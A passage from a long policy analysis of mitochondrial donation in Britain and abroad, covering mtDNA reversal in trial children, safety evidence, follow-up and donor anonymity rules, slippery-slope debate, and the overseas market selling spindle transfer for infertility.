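A trial in Greece had already shown that reversal can go further. It enrolled 25 couples who did not have mitochondrial disease and whose 159 previous rounds of IVF had produced no pregnancies. The Institute of Life, the clinic involved, reported in a statement titled *Results from the first clinical pilot study using maternal spindle transfer* that 28 attempts at MST led to six births. In all the embryos, more than 99% of the mtDNA came from the donor. The donor's share stayed above 99% in five of the children, but in the sixth the mother's share had risen to about half by birth (30 to 60%,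 depending on the tissue). A seventh child has since been born, and the trial's leader, Nuno Costa-Borges, told Science Media Centre Spain that two of the seven showed reversal. He also counted reversal in three of the eight Newcastle children.

This did not endanger the Greek children, because their mothers' mtDNA was healthy. In a child whose mother had only mutant copies, the same rise would mean a mutant load of 30 to 60%. That is still below the 80% threshold, but Hyslop and colleagues associate loads above 60% with an increased risk of symptoms. Reversal on that scale could undo much of the benefit of treatment, and it has no known upper limit. In a few of the stem cell lines, the mother's mtDNA almost completely replaced the donor's.

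Reversal seems to happen early in pregnancy. The Greek team tested embryos at the blastocyst stage and later sampled the amniotic fluid, and found that mutant load rose between the two tests, before about 15 weeks. The Newcastle team had no such measurements because it understood the HFEA's code of practice to forbid testing PNT embryos for mutant load, and none of its pregnant patients chose a prenatal test. If the mutant load in one of these pregnancies had risen to a dangerous level, the parents would have found out only after the birth. The Greek result is a reason for future patients to consider amniocentesis, although a bad result would leave them to choose between ending the pregnancy and continuing it with a known risk.

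Nobody knows why reversal occurs in some children and not in others. If the mother's mtDNA copies itself faster than the donor's, clinics could reduce the risk by choosing donors whose mtDNA competes well. If the few mitochondria carried over from her stay clumped together and end up by chance in the cells that form the body, clinics would need better ways of removing or dispersing them.

Other scientists had criticised the Greek team for trying the technique on infertile couples, but Heidi Mertes, an ethicist at Ghent University, told Science Media Centre Spain that, in hindsight, this might have been the more prudent place to start, because reversal is harmless in those cases. The HFEA's panel had reasoned the other way and began with women who had the most to gain. Starting with infertile couples limits the harm from reversal, but it exposes children to any other risks of the procedure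 when there is no disease to prevent.

### What eight children can show about safety

The births show that an embryo made by PNT can become a healthy baby, and that the treatment can greatly reduce the mutant load even when the mother has no normal mtDNA. They also make a very high rate of serious harm unlikely, but a moderate rate is still plausible. The identical twins came from one embryo, so the births count as seven independent trials. If PNT led to serious disease in one child in three, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no cases in seven trials. A harm that affected one child in 100 would probably not appear. Researchers would need about 1,000 children to detect a doubling in the rate of a birth defect from 1% to 2%, which would take Newcastle many centuries at the present pace.

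The children are also very young. Scientific American reported in July 2025 that the oldest was just over two and the youngest under five months. McFarland and colleagues gave the oldest child's age as five in their manuscript, but the published summary doesn't include an age. The younger age is more plausible because only two of the children had had the assessment due at 18 months, both with normal results.

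Some effects might take decades to appear, so good health at two years old does not rule them out. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu Xia, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report of an investigation by *Nature*, describes a 2022 experiment on mice with two different kinds of mtDNA in their cells. The mice seemed healthy at birth but later developed high blood pressure, heart problems and muscle wasting. It is unclear whether this applies to people, and most of the Newcastle children have barely any of the second kind of mtDNA.

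How safe the treatment looks also depends on the alternative. A woman with only mutant mtDNA clearly lowers her child's risk by choosing PNT over natural conception. But Mertes pointed out that a woman who would otherwise have used a donor's egg raises her child's risk by choosing PNT, because a donor's egg contains none of her mitochondria. She can reasonably accept that risk to have a genetically related child, if the clinic has explained the difference.

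### Forecasts and actual use

Before the vote in 2015, families and MPs heard several estimates of how many people the treatment would help. *Sharpening the cutting edge*, a critique of the British debate, reported that "around 10" families a year was the usual figure until 2015, and that its origin could not be traced. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* gave the researchers' estimate of 10 to 20 families a year at first, rising to around 80.

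Six days before the Commons debate, Newcastle University's *Two and a half thousand women could benefit from mitochondrial donation* gave a much larger number. It estimated that 2,473 British women of child-bearing age were at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease and that they had about 152 births a year. The researchers had counted known cases in the North East of England and scaled them up to the whole country. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre gave a range of 125 to 200 births and thought the true total was, if anything, higher.

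Smeets compared the eight births in seven years with the 150 a year in this estimate, and asked why the results had taken so long. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 152 were all the births to women at risk, including those who could use embryo testing, would prefer a donor's egg or did not want IVF. The estimate was not a forecast of births by mitochondrial donation, although campaigners invited that reading when they spoke of 2,500 women who "could benefit".

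Use has also fallen well short of the more modest forecasts. At the forecast rate of 10 to 20 families a year, the clinic would have treated 70 to 140 between the first approvals in 2018 and mid-2025, but it treated 22. In December 2016, Newcastle University said the team aimed to treat up to 25 women a year, but it took about eight years to collect eggs from 25 women.

Lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason, because NHS England (2016) had offered up to £8 million over five years for treatment costs. The pandemic caused delays, and the HFEA's policy of trying embryo testing first removed many potential patients. The supply of donors was another limit, as the university had warned. The programme relied on 25 donors, who went through 38 egg collections in total. But most of the gap arose before treatment. The 196 women referred to the Newcastle service were about 8% of the 2,473 thought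 to be at risk, and fewer than half of those referred went on to any treatment. Many women may not know that they carry a mutation, since British newborns are not screened for it, and others may have decided against IVF.

No new British total appears to have been published by December 2026. *Prevention of mitochondrial disease*, an undated page from NIHR Newcastle BRC, the research centre that supports the programme, still lists eight babies and one continuing pregnancy. Liu also gave eight in August 2026. The woman who was pregnant in July 2025 would have reached her due date long before then, but the clinic does not seem to have announced the outcome.

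## Follow-up of the children and what they may learn about the donor

After a birth, the HFEA still supervises the clinic but has no authority over the family. The clinic must plan and offer medical follow-up, which the parents may refuse. From the age of 16, the child can ask the HFEA for some information about the woman who donated the egg, but the HFEA may never reveal her name.

### What the clinic must do

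According to the HFEA's letter of October 2015, a clinic must have a documented process for monitoring the children, including long-term medical follow-up, "where patients have consented". Each year it must tell the HFEA how many families are taking part and report the outcomes without identifying anyone. It must also report adverse incidents, according to the bioethicist Tetsuya Ishii in *Should Long-Term Follow-up Post-Mitochondrial Replacement be Left up to Physicians* (2019).

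In 2013 the HFEA advised the government that clinics would need to "ensure" follow-up research on patients and children (Research Professional News, *Research central to mitochondria replacement therapy plans*, 2013). The final duty is weaker, but offering the appointments is about all a clinic can ensure.

### The Newcastle schedule

The Newcastle team asked groups of patients what follow-up they would accept. Parents were keen to take part, but they did not want to "medicalise" a healthy child and hoped to keep hospital visits to a minimum, according to Craven, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*. The team therefore relied mainly on the checks that the NHS gives every child, and added a few of its own:

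| Age | What the team offers | Part of ordinary NHS care? |
|---|---|---|
| Before birth | Close monitoring of the pregnancy | Partly |
| Birth | Examination before leaving hospital, and tests for mutant mtDNA | Examination only |
| Early childhood | A little extra information collected at vaccinations and health visitor appointments | Mostly |
| 3 to 6 months | Heart review by a specialist | No |
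| 18 months | Detailed assessment of development | No |
| Up to 5 years | Appointments with an expert in childhood mitochondrial disease, if the parents want them | No |

The 2018 plan did not include the heart review. McFarland and colleagues added it for all the children, apparently because of the girl with the abnormal heart rhythm. The team chose 18 months for the main assessment because children should be walking and talking by then.

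The NHS provides this care, so taxpayers pay for the examinations. Families may still have to spend time and money travelling to Newcastle, since the service takes patients from all over the UK.

Robert McFarland, who directs the NHS service, called the process "thorough" because it picks up even minor conditions, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK*. That fits the first two years, but a schedule that ends at age five would miss several of the diseases the treatment is meant to prevent. Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, which runs in most of the Newcastle children's families, usually appears in young adulthood. Ishii notes that another mitochondrial disease, MERRF, can begin around age 40.

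Ishii would follow the children until some years after the family's disease normally appears, or for about two decades for diseases of childhood and adolescence. McFarland and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were assessing the children over the long term. For the families with Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, occasional eye tests in early adulthood would provide much of the missing evidence.

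### Why parents can refuse

The power to make the Regulations did not cover follow-up, though Parliament could change that with a new Act. The Department of Health also foresaw "difficulties" in placing a legal duty on families (quoted in Appleby, 2015, *The ethical challenges of the clinical introduction of mitochondrial replacement techniques*).

Those difficulties are harder to overcome, because a court would have to punish parents who stayed away or order tests on a healthy child against their wishes. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A state may interfere only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate, and the interference is necessary and proportionate. Appleby applied this test to a different proposal, forcing parents to tell children how they were conceived, and thought the evidence of risk was too weak to justify it. Compulsory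 blood tests would probably be at least as hard to justify, since they are physically intrusive and a healthy child may gain little from them.

A clinic could instead refuse to treat couples who would not agree in advance to follow-up. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics had wanted this, and a commentary in BioNews argued that clinics "can, and must, insist" on it. Couples are asking for a treatment whose risks only follow-up can reveal, so it seems reasonable to ask for their help. But women with no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child might feel unable to say no. They could also withdraw after the birth, when the clinic could no longer withhold treatment.

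Encouraging families to take part in follow-up has worked so far. McFarland and colleagues had blood results and health information for all eight children, so no family had refused altogether.

Appleby expects that the children could opt out of follow-up at 18, and perhaps earlier. Ishii would let them refuse as adults only if tests had shown that they were free of mitochondrial disease. That condition is hard to defend, because a competent adult can normally refuse a medical examination even when ill.

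### What is lost when a family withdraws

The first child born after MST was a boy whose mother carried a mutation for Leigh syndrome. An American team had treated her in a joint project with a clinic in Mexico. Ishii reports mutant loads of 2.36% to 9.23% in the boy's tissues. The team planned to follow him until he was 18, but his parents declined further genetic tests, and by 2019 nobody had published anything about his health for two years. According to the review *Mitochondrial DNA Replacement Techniques to Prevent Human Mitochondrial Diseases*, he will probably stay free of the disease because his loads were so low, but researchers cannot check whether the loads have stayed low without further tests.

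If one family does not take part, a large part of the evidence can be lost. The American clinic that injected donors' cytoplasm into eggs surveyed its families more than a decade later. It had helped 13 couples to have 17 children, but the parents of quadruplets did not reply, so the survey missed nearly a quarter of the children. Ishii suggests that these parents may have feared publicity. At Newcastle, the follow-up would lose two of the eight children if the twins' parents withdrew.

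Withdrawals can also bias the results. Suppose four of 40 children develop a problem, a rate of 10%, and ten families with one child each leave the study. If they leave for unrelated reasons, researchers would expect to find about three cases among the remaining 30 children, still 10%. If all four affected families leave, perhaps because they are tired of hospitals, researchers would find no cases. If all four stay for the specialist care, the rate would appear to be 13%. Researchers could not tell which of these had happened without knowing something about the children who left.

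The Nuffield Council recommended a central register for long-term follow-up. The register could help researchers find families who had moved house, but it would not help with families who refused to take part.

### The next generation

The HFEA's follow-up requirements and the right to information about the donor apply only to children born from mitochondrial donation. If a girl born from the treatment later conceives naturally, there will be no duty to follow up her child, and the child will have no right to ask the HFEA about the donor, despite inheriting the donor's mtDNA. The mother could still seek advice from the Newcastle service as a patient if she carried a harmful mutation.

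Ishii cites several reviews that called for follow-up across generations. This would depend on a daughter knowing how she was conceived. Only one of 12 parents in the American cytoplasm survey had told their children. Appleby therefore proposed that clinics treat only couples who intended to tell their child by adulthood. He accepted that they might change their minds, but thought the child needed the information for her own medical care. The HFEA addressed this in guidance to clinics on the importance of telling children about their origins.

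Appleby also wanted clinics to favour boys at first, by sorting sperm before fertilisation. The method he described produced samples that were 74% male on average, so about a quarter of the children would still have been girls.

### The donor's legal position

Part 3 of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 treats a mitochondrial donor differently from a woman who donates an egg for ordinary IVF:

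| Question | Ordinary egg donor | Mitochondrial donor |
|---|---|---|
| Is she a legal parent? | No | No |
| What can the child learn at 16? | Non-identifying information | Non-identifying information |
| Can the child learn her identity at 18? | Yes, for donations since April 2005 | No |
| Can the HFEA tell her that the child has asked? | Yes | No |
| Can the child ask about others born from her donations? | Yes | No |
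| Can the child check whether a future spouse is related through her? | Yes | No |
| Can she ask how many children were born, their sex and year of birth? | Yes | Yes |

Section 31ZA of the Act, *Request for information as to genetic parentage etc*, sets the minimum age of 16 for applicants. The HFEA must give the applicant an opportunity for counselling before it can release the donor's screening tests, her medical and family history, and any description she has given of herself. Someone whose parents have told them nothing can also ask whether the register shows that they had a mitochondrial donor. The HFEA must leave out anything that could identify the donor or another child born from her donations, even when combined with what the applicant probably already knows.

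The rule about future spouses makes biological sense. People conceived with eggs from the same ordinary donor are half-siblings who share about a quarter of their nuclear DNA, which raises the risk of inherited disease in any children they have together. People with the same mitochondrial donor share her mtDNA but inherit no nuclear DNA from her.

Part 3 also prevents the donor from using her donation alone as grounds for a parental order, the court order that transfers legal parenthood after surrogacy.

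In three cases, the donor was related to the intended father, so Hyslop and colleagues had to fertilise her eggs with another man's sperm. These families presumably know who she is. Part 3 limits what the HFEA can disclose, but does not stop parents from telling their child.

### Should the child be able to learn her name?

The government argued in 2014 that the parents provide "99.9 per cent" of the child's genes and that any relationship with the donor is remote. It also repeated its claim that mtDNA does not affect personal characteristics. Appleby replies in *Should mitochondrial donation be anonymous?* that these biological differences do not in themselves justify anonymity. People may want to know about a donor for many reasons besides resemblance, and those conceived with donated eggs or sperm do not typically regard the donor as a parent. He would give mitochondrial donors the same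 open status as egg and sperm donors.

The philosopher Reuven Brandt accepts the government's conclusion but rejects two common arguments for it. In *Genetic Fallacies?*, he says he thinks it is still unsettled whether mtDNA affects traits such as extraversion. The second argument is that the donor has no unique genetic link to the child, because her maternal relatives have much the same mtDNA. But a sperm donor with two identical brothers has no unique link either, and hardly anyone would deny that donor's child his name.

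Brandt argues that a child loses less by not knowing a mitochondrial donor than by not knowing an ordinary egg donor. Some philosophers think that people learn about themselves by knowing the relatives they resemble. A child born after mitochondrial donation will usually grow up with the two people who supplied her nuclear DNA, whereas a child from an ordinary donated egg does not grow up with her genetic mother. Brandt also doubts that children will feel the same distress about an unknown mitochondrial donor, since society has never attached much importance to inheriting mitochondria.

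That prediction may be right, but the public debate influenced how much importance people attached to mitochondria. Turkmendag (2018), in *It is just a 'battery'*, argues that playing down their significance helped to distinguish mitochondrial donation from other kinds of donation. David Albert Jones, a Catholic bioethicist, disagrees with the government and calls knowledge of one's biological origins "a fundamental human right" in the Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Anscombe Centre Raises Ethical Problems with ‘Three Parent Baby’ Genetic Manipulation*. The courts have not gone that far, and the legal scholar Benedict Douglas considers the British rule consistent with earlier decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

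Another worry is that fewer women would donate if children could later identify them. Donors were already in short supply at Newcastle, so losing even a few could delay treatment.

Brandt's argument justifies giving the child a weaker claim than a child from an ordinary donated egg, but the Regulations are stricter than the argument requires. They stop the HFEA from passing on a donor's name even if she would be happy for the child to have it. New regulations could let donors choose whether to be named, which would protect those who want anonymity and should not reduce the number of donors. Making openness compulsory later would be unfair to women who had donated on the promise of anonymity.

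### How the births became public

Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation treatment* (2025) notes that the HFEA publishes its decisions on individual patients. People could therefore count the approvals, but they could not know whether any children had been born until May 2023, when The Guardian reported the first births after a freedom of information request. The HFEA told the newspaper that there had been fewer than five births, and withheld the exact number to avoid identifying anyone.

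That month, the HFEA published a statement, *Mitochondrial donation treatment*, that gave the number of approvals but not the number of births. The HFEA said the Newcastle team hoped to publish "shortly", but the detailed results appeared 26 months later. Robin Lovell-Badge said in 2023 that he wanted to know how well the technique had worked and whether the babies were free of disease. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, described the births as the next step in a "slow and cautious process".

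The families had good reason to want privacy. There were fewer than five children, so an acquaintance might have recognised one of them from a sex, birth date or illness alone. The children had not consented to publicity, and parents who feared exposure might have withdrawn from follow-up, leaving the public with less evidence.

Parliament had permitted the treatment before anyone could know its effects on children, and the NHS was paying for it. Couples considering treatment needed to know about reversal. The clinic could tell its own patients, but outside scientists could not check the clinic's interpretation until it published.

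Some delay in reporting results was reasonable, because results from two or three babies could easily mislead and the 18-month assessments took time. Waiting for a newspaper to ask whether there had been any births is harder to justify, because the HFEA could have volunteered its answer, "fewer than five", without identifying anyone.

The 2025 papers disclosed far more, listing each child's sex, birth weight and mutant load, along with the mother's age and mutation. These details could affect the donors' anonymity arrangements, because the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 lets a donor ask for the sex and year of birth of the children born from her eggs. If she learned of two boys born in the same year, she might recognise the twins in the published table and learn which disease runs in their family. The Act allows the HFEA to refuse such a request when special circumstances make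 identification more likely.

The HFEA already receives an annual report that identifies nobody, and could publish the number of families in follow-up and an approximate number of births. Publishing exact totals would be riskier because the 2025 paper gives the age and mutation of the woman who was still pregnant, so a change from eight to nine could reveal the outcome of her pregnancy. An annual figure of "fewer than five" new births would avoid this. The HFEA could report any serious new risk separately, without identifying the child concerned.

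## Whether the exception has stayed narrow

Opponents in 2015 feared both the treatment and what the vote would lead to. Fiona Bruce warned MPs that there would be no going back for society, and the Attorney General worried about the precedent. These are slippery slope arguments, which come in two forms.

One version of the slippery slope argument is that whatever justified mitochondrial donation would also justify something more radical, such as editing an embryo's nuclear DNA, so people who accept the first have no principled ground for refusing the second. The other version is a political prediction. Once Parliament has permitted one heritable change, the public gets used to the idea and scientists and officials gain experience of it, so another exception passes more easily, whether or not the reasons for it are good.

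### Would the same reasons justify the next exception?

Supporters gave several reasons in 2015. Two further steps were the obvious candidates to come next, and the reasons extend to them unevenly:

| Reason given for mitochondrial donation | Editing a nuclear gene to prevent serious disease | Mitochondrial donation for infertility |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents a serious disease | Applies | Does not apply |
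| Some women have no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child | Applies to a few couples | Applies, if the treatment works |
| It leaves nuclear DNA alone | Does not apply | Applies |
| The clinic uses a donor's mtDNA whole and cannot redesign it | Does not apply | Applies |

When both partners in a couple have cystic fibrosis, each has two faulty copies of the gene, so every embryo they make will have the disease and testing cannot find a healthy one. They are in the same position as the Newcastle patient with only mutant mtDNA. Anyone who supported her treatment simply because it let her have a healthy child of her own has the same reason to support editing for such a couple, if it ever becomes safe enough.

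Such couples are very rare. Far more often both partners are healthy carriers, and on average three in four of their embryos will not have the disease, so embryo testing usually works for them. But the HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023), a set of proposals for changing the Act, suggests that editing combined with testing might eventually be more efficient than testing alone. Efficiency is a much broader justification than having no alternative, because it would cover carrier couples too. It also seems inconsistent with the HFEA's policy of refusing mitochondrial donation to women for whom embryo testing is likely to work.

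The argument from reasons therefore works against only some supporters. Those who thought the difference between nuclear and mitochondrial DNA mattered can accept mitochondrial donation but not changes to nuclear DNA, as Parliament did. Their best reason is that a clinic able to edit one nuclear gene could edit many others. This is a worry about what one permission might lead to, so they can hardly dismiss slippery slope arguments altogether.

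Six years after it approved mitochondrial donation in principle, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics extended the reasoning to heritable editing and concluded that it could be acceptable in some circumstances. Karen Yeung, who chaired the working group, called editing "not morally unacceptable in itself", as Williams reported in *The Scientist* in July 2018. The conclusion was not confined to disease, and according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Genome editing and human reproduction*, it concerned interventions "to influence the characteristics of future generations". The Council did not ask for an immediate change in the law and wanted a broad public debate before any change.

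David King of Human Genetics Alert called the report "an absolute disgrace", according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. Opponents like King see the change in the Council's position from 2012 to 2018 as a slippery slope, while the Council sees it as the result of applying a sound principle consistently. A slippery slope argument cannot settle their disagreement about whether editing is wrong, because it assumes that the end point is bad.

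### The British record since 2015

Ministers have amended the Regulations at least once, adding regulation 18A for single people who apply for a parental order after surrogacy. Under this regulation, the mitochondrial donor does not count as someone whose eggs were used to create the embryo. No known amendment changes the purpose of the treatment, the two permitted techniques or the approval of each patient.

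As of December 2026, editing nuclear DNA in reproduction is still a crime. The Medical Research Council, which funds much British research on the subject, confirmed in February that heritable changes "are prohibited by law in the UK" (*Genome editing in human cells*). Lifting that ban would take a new Act, and the government has not introduced one.

The HFEA has asked for a new Act, but its 2023 proposals did not recommend permitting genome editing "at this time". The HFEA acknowledged that editing "might be useful for some patients", but described serious problems of safety, effectiveness and ethics. Doctors may one day be able to deliver editing chemicals directly to the ovaries or testes. The current Act would not cover this because the work would take place inside the body, and the HFEA thought the government should consider bringing it within the law.

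Critics paid more attention to another proposal, in which the HFEA asked for a quicker way to change the limits in the Act. At present Parliament must amend the Act itself to change many of them, and it rarely finds the time. The HFEA suggested using the power that Parliament created in 2008 for mitochondrial donation as a model, and gave the 14-day limit on embryo research as an example of a limit that could be changed this way.

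This is the best evidence for the political prediction, since a regulator, the HFEA, was citing the exception as a precedent. But it wanted to copy the procedure. A longer limit on research would not permit any heritable change, and the HFEA promised public debate before Parliament decided. The procedure still matters because, if Parliament created a similar power for nuclear editing, ministers could later legalise it with a text that neither House could amend, perhaps after another 90-minute debate.

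The Center for Genetics and Society had warned of something close to this in *A Campaign to Legalize Heritable Genome Editing in the UK?*, which described a plan to eventually ask Parliament to "flip the switch". The suspicion had some basis. Before the proposals came out, a scientist advising the HFEA said that it was discussing changes that could pave the way for editing, according to the Center's *UK fertility watchdog considers laws for gene editing and lab-grown eggs*. The final proposals did not go that far. They included "sandboxes", or closely supervised trials of new techniques, but these could not involve anything the Act prohibits.

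Even the modest proposals have made little progress. In March 2026 the health department's chief scientific adviser agreed to consider how to take them forward, according to the HFEA's minutes. Two months later the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, did not mention them. The HFEA's chair called this disappointing.

The 14-day rule is under more immediate pressure than the germline ban. An independent ethics body has recommended extending the limit to 30 days, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. The body was presumably the Nuffield Council, which had planned to report on the rule in autumn 2026.

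The political prediction has not come true in Britain so far, but eleven years is a short test. After the original Act of 1990, Parliament took 18 years to create the power to make an exception, and ministers took seven more to use it. Gene editing is also becoming more practical, and in 2026 *The Guardian* thought it necessary to argue against lifting the ban, as The Christian Institute's *‘Clamour to tinker with human germline must be resisted’* reported.

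If Parliament ever permits editing, opponents will say the 2015 vote led to it. That will be hard to prove, because CRISPR, the modern editing method, arrived at about the same time and started the same debate in countries that had made no such exception. The first children with edited genes were born in China in 2018. In South Africa, a national ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, withdrew it in 2025 after objections, and began a wider consultation with a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 (Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026)).

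### Australia's exception

Australia is the clearest case of a country following Britain's example. Its law already made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of 15 years, to alter the genome of a human cell so that descendants could inherit the change. In 2022 the Australian Parliament passed the Mitochondrial Donation Law Reform (Maeve's Law) Act, named after a girl with Leigh syndrome. The Act kept the offence but exempted work done under a mitochondrial donation licence.

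Australia's prohibition described mitochondrial donation as a heritable change to the genome, and legislators made an exception for it without having to deny this. This was more straightforward than the British government's claim that the treatment was not genetic modification, and it does not seem to have made the law harder to pass.

The Australian law is more cautious than the British one in that it permits research, training and a clinical trial first, and leaves ordinary clinical use to a later stage. The Nuffield Council had recommended a similar order for Britain in 2012. In Australia, children born from the treatment can also learn the donor's identity at 18. But the Australian law covers more techniques. It recognises five, including polar body transfers, which the British Regulations do not allow in treatment.

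Monash University in Melbourne is responsible for the trial, which has A$15 million of public money. Mary Herbert, a reproductive biologist who helped to develop the British programme at Newcastle, now works at Monash and is leading a clinical trial, according to Liu. Australia therefore took both expertise and a legal idea from Britain, but it did not extend the purpose beyond preventing mitochondrial disease.

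### The American budget clause

The United States moved in the opposite direction. In December 2015, ten months after the British vote, Congress added a clause to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The clause works indirectly:

1. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment of this kind in patients must first apply to the FDA.
2. The clause forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable genetic modification.
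3. The law then treats the application as never received, so the trial cannot begin.

Congress used a budget clause to prevent the only body that could approve a trial of mitochondrial donation from reading the application. It did not make the procedure a crime or decide that it was unsafe. The clause expires with the budget that contains it, but Congress has repeatedly renewed it. In 2019 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives left it out of a draft budget, and the full committee put it back.

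It is debatable whether the wording covers the male-only trials that the American expert committee had recommended. The FDA is not known to have accepted such an application.

Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that the American legal barriers harm infertile patients and their children. This argument depends on the treatment working for infertility, which nobody has yet established. A stronger objection is that the clause prevents researchers from testing whether it works. It blocks careful trials as well as reckless ones, and American patients can still travel to countries with fewer rules.

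### The first birth, after treatment in Mexico

The parents of the first child born after MST went to John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York. The mother, a carrier of Leigh syndrome, had no symptoms but had lost two children to the disease and miscarried four times. According to *Three-parent babies*, a review of the techniques, Zhang's team reconstructed and fertilised five eggs. Four became blastocysts, and only one of these had normal chromosomes. The team made the embryos in New York and transferred one to the mother's womb in Guadalajara, Mexico (Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*).

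The boy was born in April 2016, so the transfer probably took place in July or August 2015, after the British vote but before the Regulations came into force. The HFEA was therefore probably mistaken when it told clinics in October 2015 that no clinic in the world had yet offered the treatment. Congress had not yet passed the American budget clause, so the clause cannot explain the choice of Mexico, though Zhang would already have needed the FDA's permission for a trial in the United States.

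The mother's reasons for treatment fell well within the purpose of the British exception. What the case lacked was a regulator's supervision.

Zhang soon extended his plans beyond disease, founding a company, Darwin Life, to offer the technique as an infertility treatment to women aged 42 to 47 (Genetic Literacy Project's *Darwin Life* (2017)). BioEdge reported that his New York clinic advertised it as a way to "reverse the effects of age" on eggs, at roughly $80,000 for treatment in Guadalajara. In August 2017 the FDA told him to stop.

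Other doctors were already using mitochondrial donation for infertility. In October 2016 Valery Zukin, who ran a clinic in Kyiv, announced that two infertile patients were 20 weeks pregnant. He said ethics committees had approved the work. BioEdge reported that Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society argued at the time that permitting the technique for disease would make it easier for clinics to sell it for other purposes.

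### Selling mitochondrial donation for infertility

By 2026 there was an international market for mitochondrial donation. That summer *Nature* published an investigation of clinics that sell it to women without mitochondrial disease. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* reports that the investigation found clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine advertising it at more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. According to Liu's account of the investigation, one clinic in Kyiv offered packages from $7,400, less than a tenth of Zhang's price in 2017.

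The clinics market the technique to older women, for whom IVF is less likely to work. Liu cites American figures for 2024 in which 26% of women aged 35 to 37 had a baby after their first embryo transfer, compared with 8% of those aged 41 or 42. The clinics claim that an older woman's eggs fail because their mitochondria have aged, and that moving her chromosomes into a younger woman's egg solves this. The head of one group in the Philippines said that the eggs of a 40-year-old could return to the age of 25.

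Two of the steps in that argument lack support. It is not clear that worn-out mitochondria are the main reason older eggs fail. Errors in the number of chromosomes become much more common with age, and the transfer does not replace the patient's chromosomes. Robin Lovell-Badge told *Nature*, according to Liu, that there was "almost no evidence" that women seeking fertility treatment have too few mitochondria or poor ones. Even if he is wrong, clinics would still need to show that the transfer leads to more births.

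Some clinics cite an experiment in which the technique helped the eggs of subfertile mice develop into healthy pups. This may be the experiment in Costa-Borges, Spath and colleagues (2020), *Maternal spindle transfer overcomes embryo developmental arrest caused by ooplasmic defects*. Results from mice with a known defect in the cytoplasm of their eggs are a poor guide to how the technique would work in women whose eggs are simply old.

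The human evidence amounts to a few small studies without control groups. The Greek trial is the most encouraging of them, but its results are less so when divided by age:

| Study | Participants | Gave birth |
|---|---|---|
| Greek trial (2023), under 36 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Greek trial (2023), aged 36 to 39 | 19 | 3 (16%) |
| Separate study (2019) | 30 | 1 (3%) |

The age difference in the Greek trial could be due to chance. If the six births had been spread randomly among the 25 women, the younger group would have had three or more about one time in eight. But the trial included nobody aged 40 or over, so it offers no direct evidence about many of the women the clinics hope to attract.

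The 2019 result is more relevant and much worse. *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women* (Mullin, 2019) reported that doctors at a Ukrainian clinic found the technique ineffective for women aged 37 and over, probably based on the same patients. With one birth among 30 women, the sample is too small to prove that the technique does nothing, but the result gives no reason to pay for it.

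Patients should also consider that a donor egg used in ordinary IVF would give an older woman a much better chance of having a baby than her own eggs would, though the baby would not be genetically hers. Mitochondrial donation uses up that egg to try to preserve the genetic link, with an unknown chance of success.

Several scientists condemned the trade. According to Liu, Herbert called it fundamentally wrong to sell people desperate for children an expensive treatment without supporting data. Nikolaos Polyzos, a fertility specialist in Barcelona, thought governments should ban the technique outside clinical trials. Nuno Costa-Borges, who led the Greek trial, believes the technique can help more embryos reach the blastocyst stage. But he warned *Nature* that his study was small and had no control group.

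Nobody knows how many children the clinics have produced, and many of them may have no long-term follow-up. Any harm could therefore go unnoticed.

Reversal may add to the pressure to use the technique for infertility. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026) write in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* that recent data raise questions about how reliably the technique prevents disease. Developers who lose confidence in it for that purpose may see infertility, where reversal matters much less, as a safer and larger market.

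### What kept British clinics out of this market

British clinics would have had many potential customers for a wider use of mitochondrial donation. The HFEA counted nearly 52,000 IVF patients in 2021, but it had approved only 35 women for mitochondrial donation by July 2025. Most fertility clinics in the UK are private and compete for patients, and the NHS funded only 24% of IVF cycles in England in 2021.

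Clinics sell "add-ons", optional extras such as additional tests or drugs, and many have little evidence behind them. The HFEA publishes ratings and recommends that clinics discuss the risks and benefits, but in its 2023 proposals it complained that it has no power to stop clinics from offering unproven ones. This suggests that clinics might also have sold mitochondrial donation to older women, another unproven treatment, if the Act had not made it a crime.

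Embryo testing shows how differently an exception can develop when a regulator is allowed to widen it. The HFEA's list of conditions for which clinics may test now has more than 2,000 entries, and applications rose from 45 to 84 in the year to March 2026. There are thousands of serious genetic diseases, so this growth does not prove that standards have slipped. The HFEA is reviewing the list because better treatment may mean that some conditions are no longer serious enough to qualify. But Parliament did not vote on each condition, whereas it would have to vote on a new use of mitochondrial donation.

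Other factors helped keep the exception narrow. Britain's only licensed clinic works with an NHS service and had spent years on mitochondrial disease, so it had less to gain from a mass market than a private chain would. The treatment is difficult, and donors are scarce. The disease is rare, which limits the number of patients who might campaign for wider access. None of these factors would have been enough alone, since clinics abroad face the same technical difficulties and shortage of evidence but still sell the treatment.

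The ban has also survived because successive governments have not found time to rewrite the Act, so it could be less secure than it looks. When a government does bring in a fertility bill, members will be able to propose amendments on any of these subjects.

### Did the British law encourage the clinics abroad?

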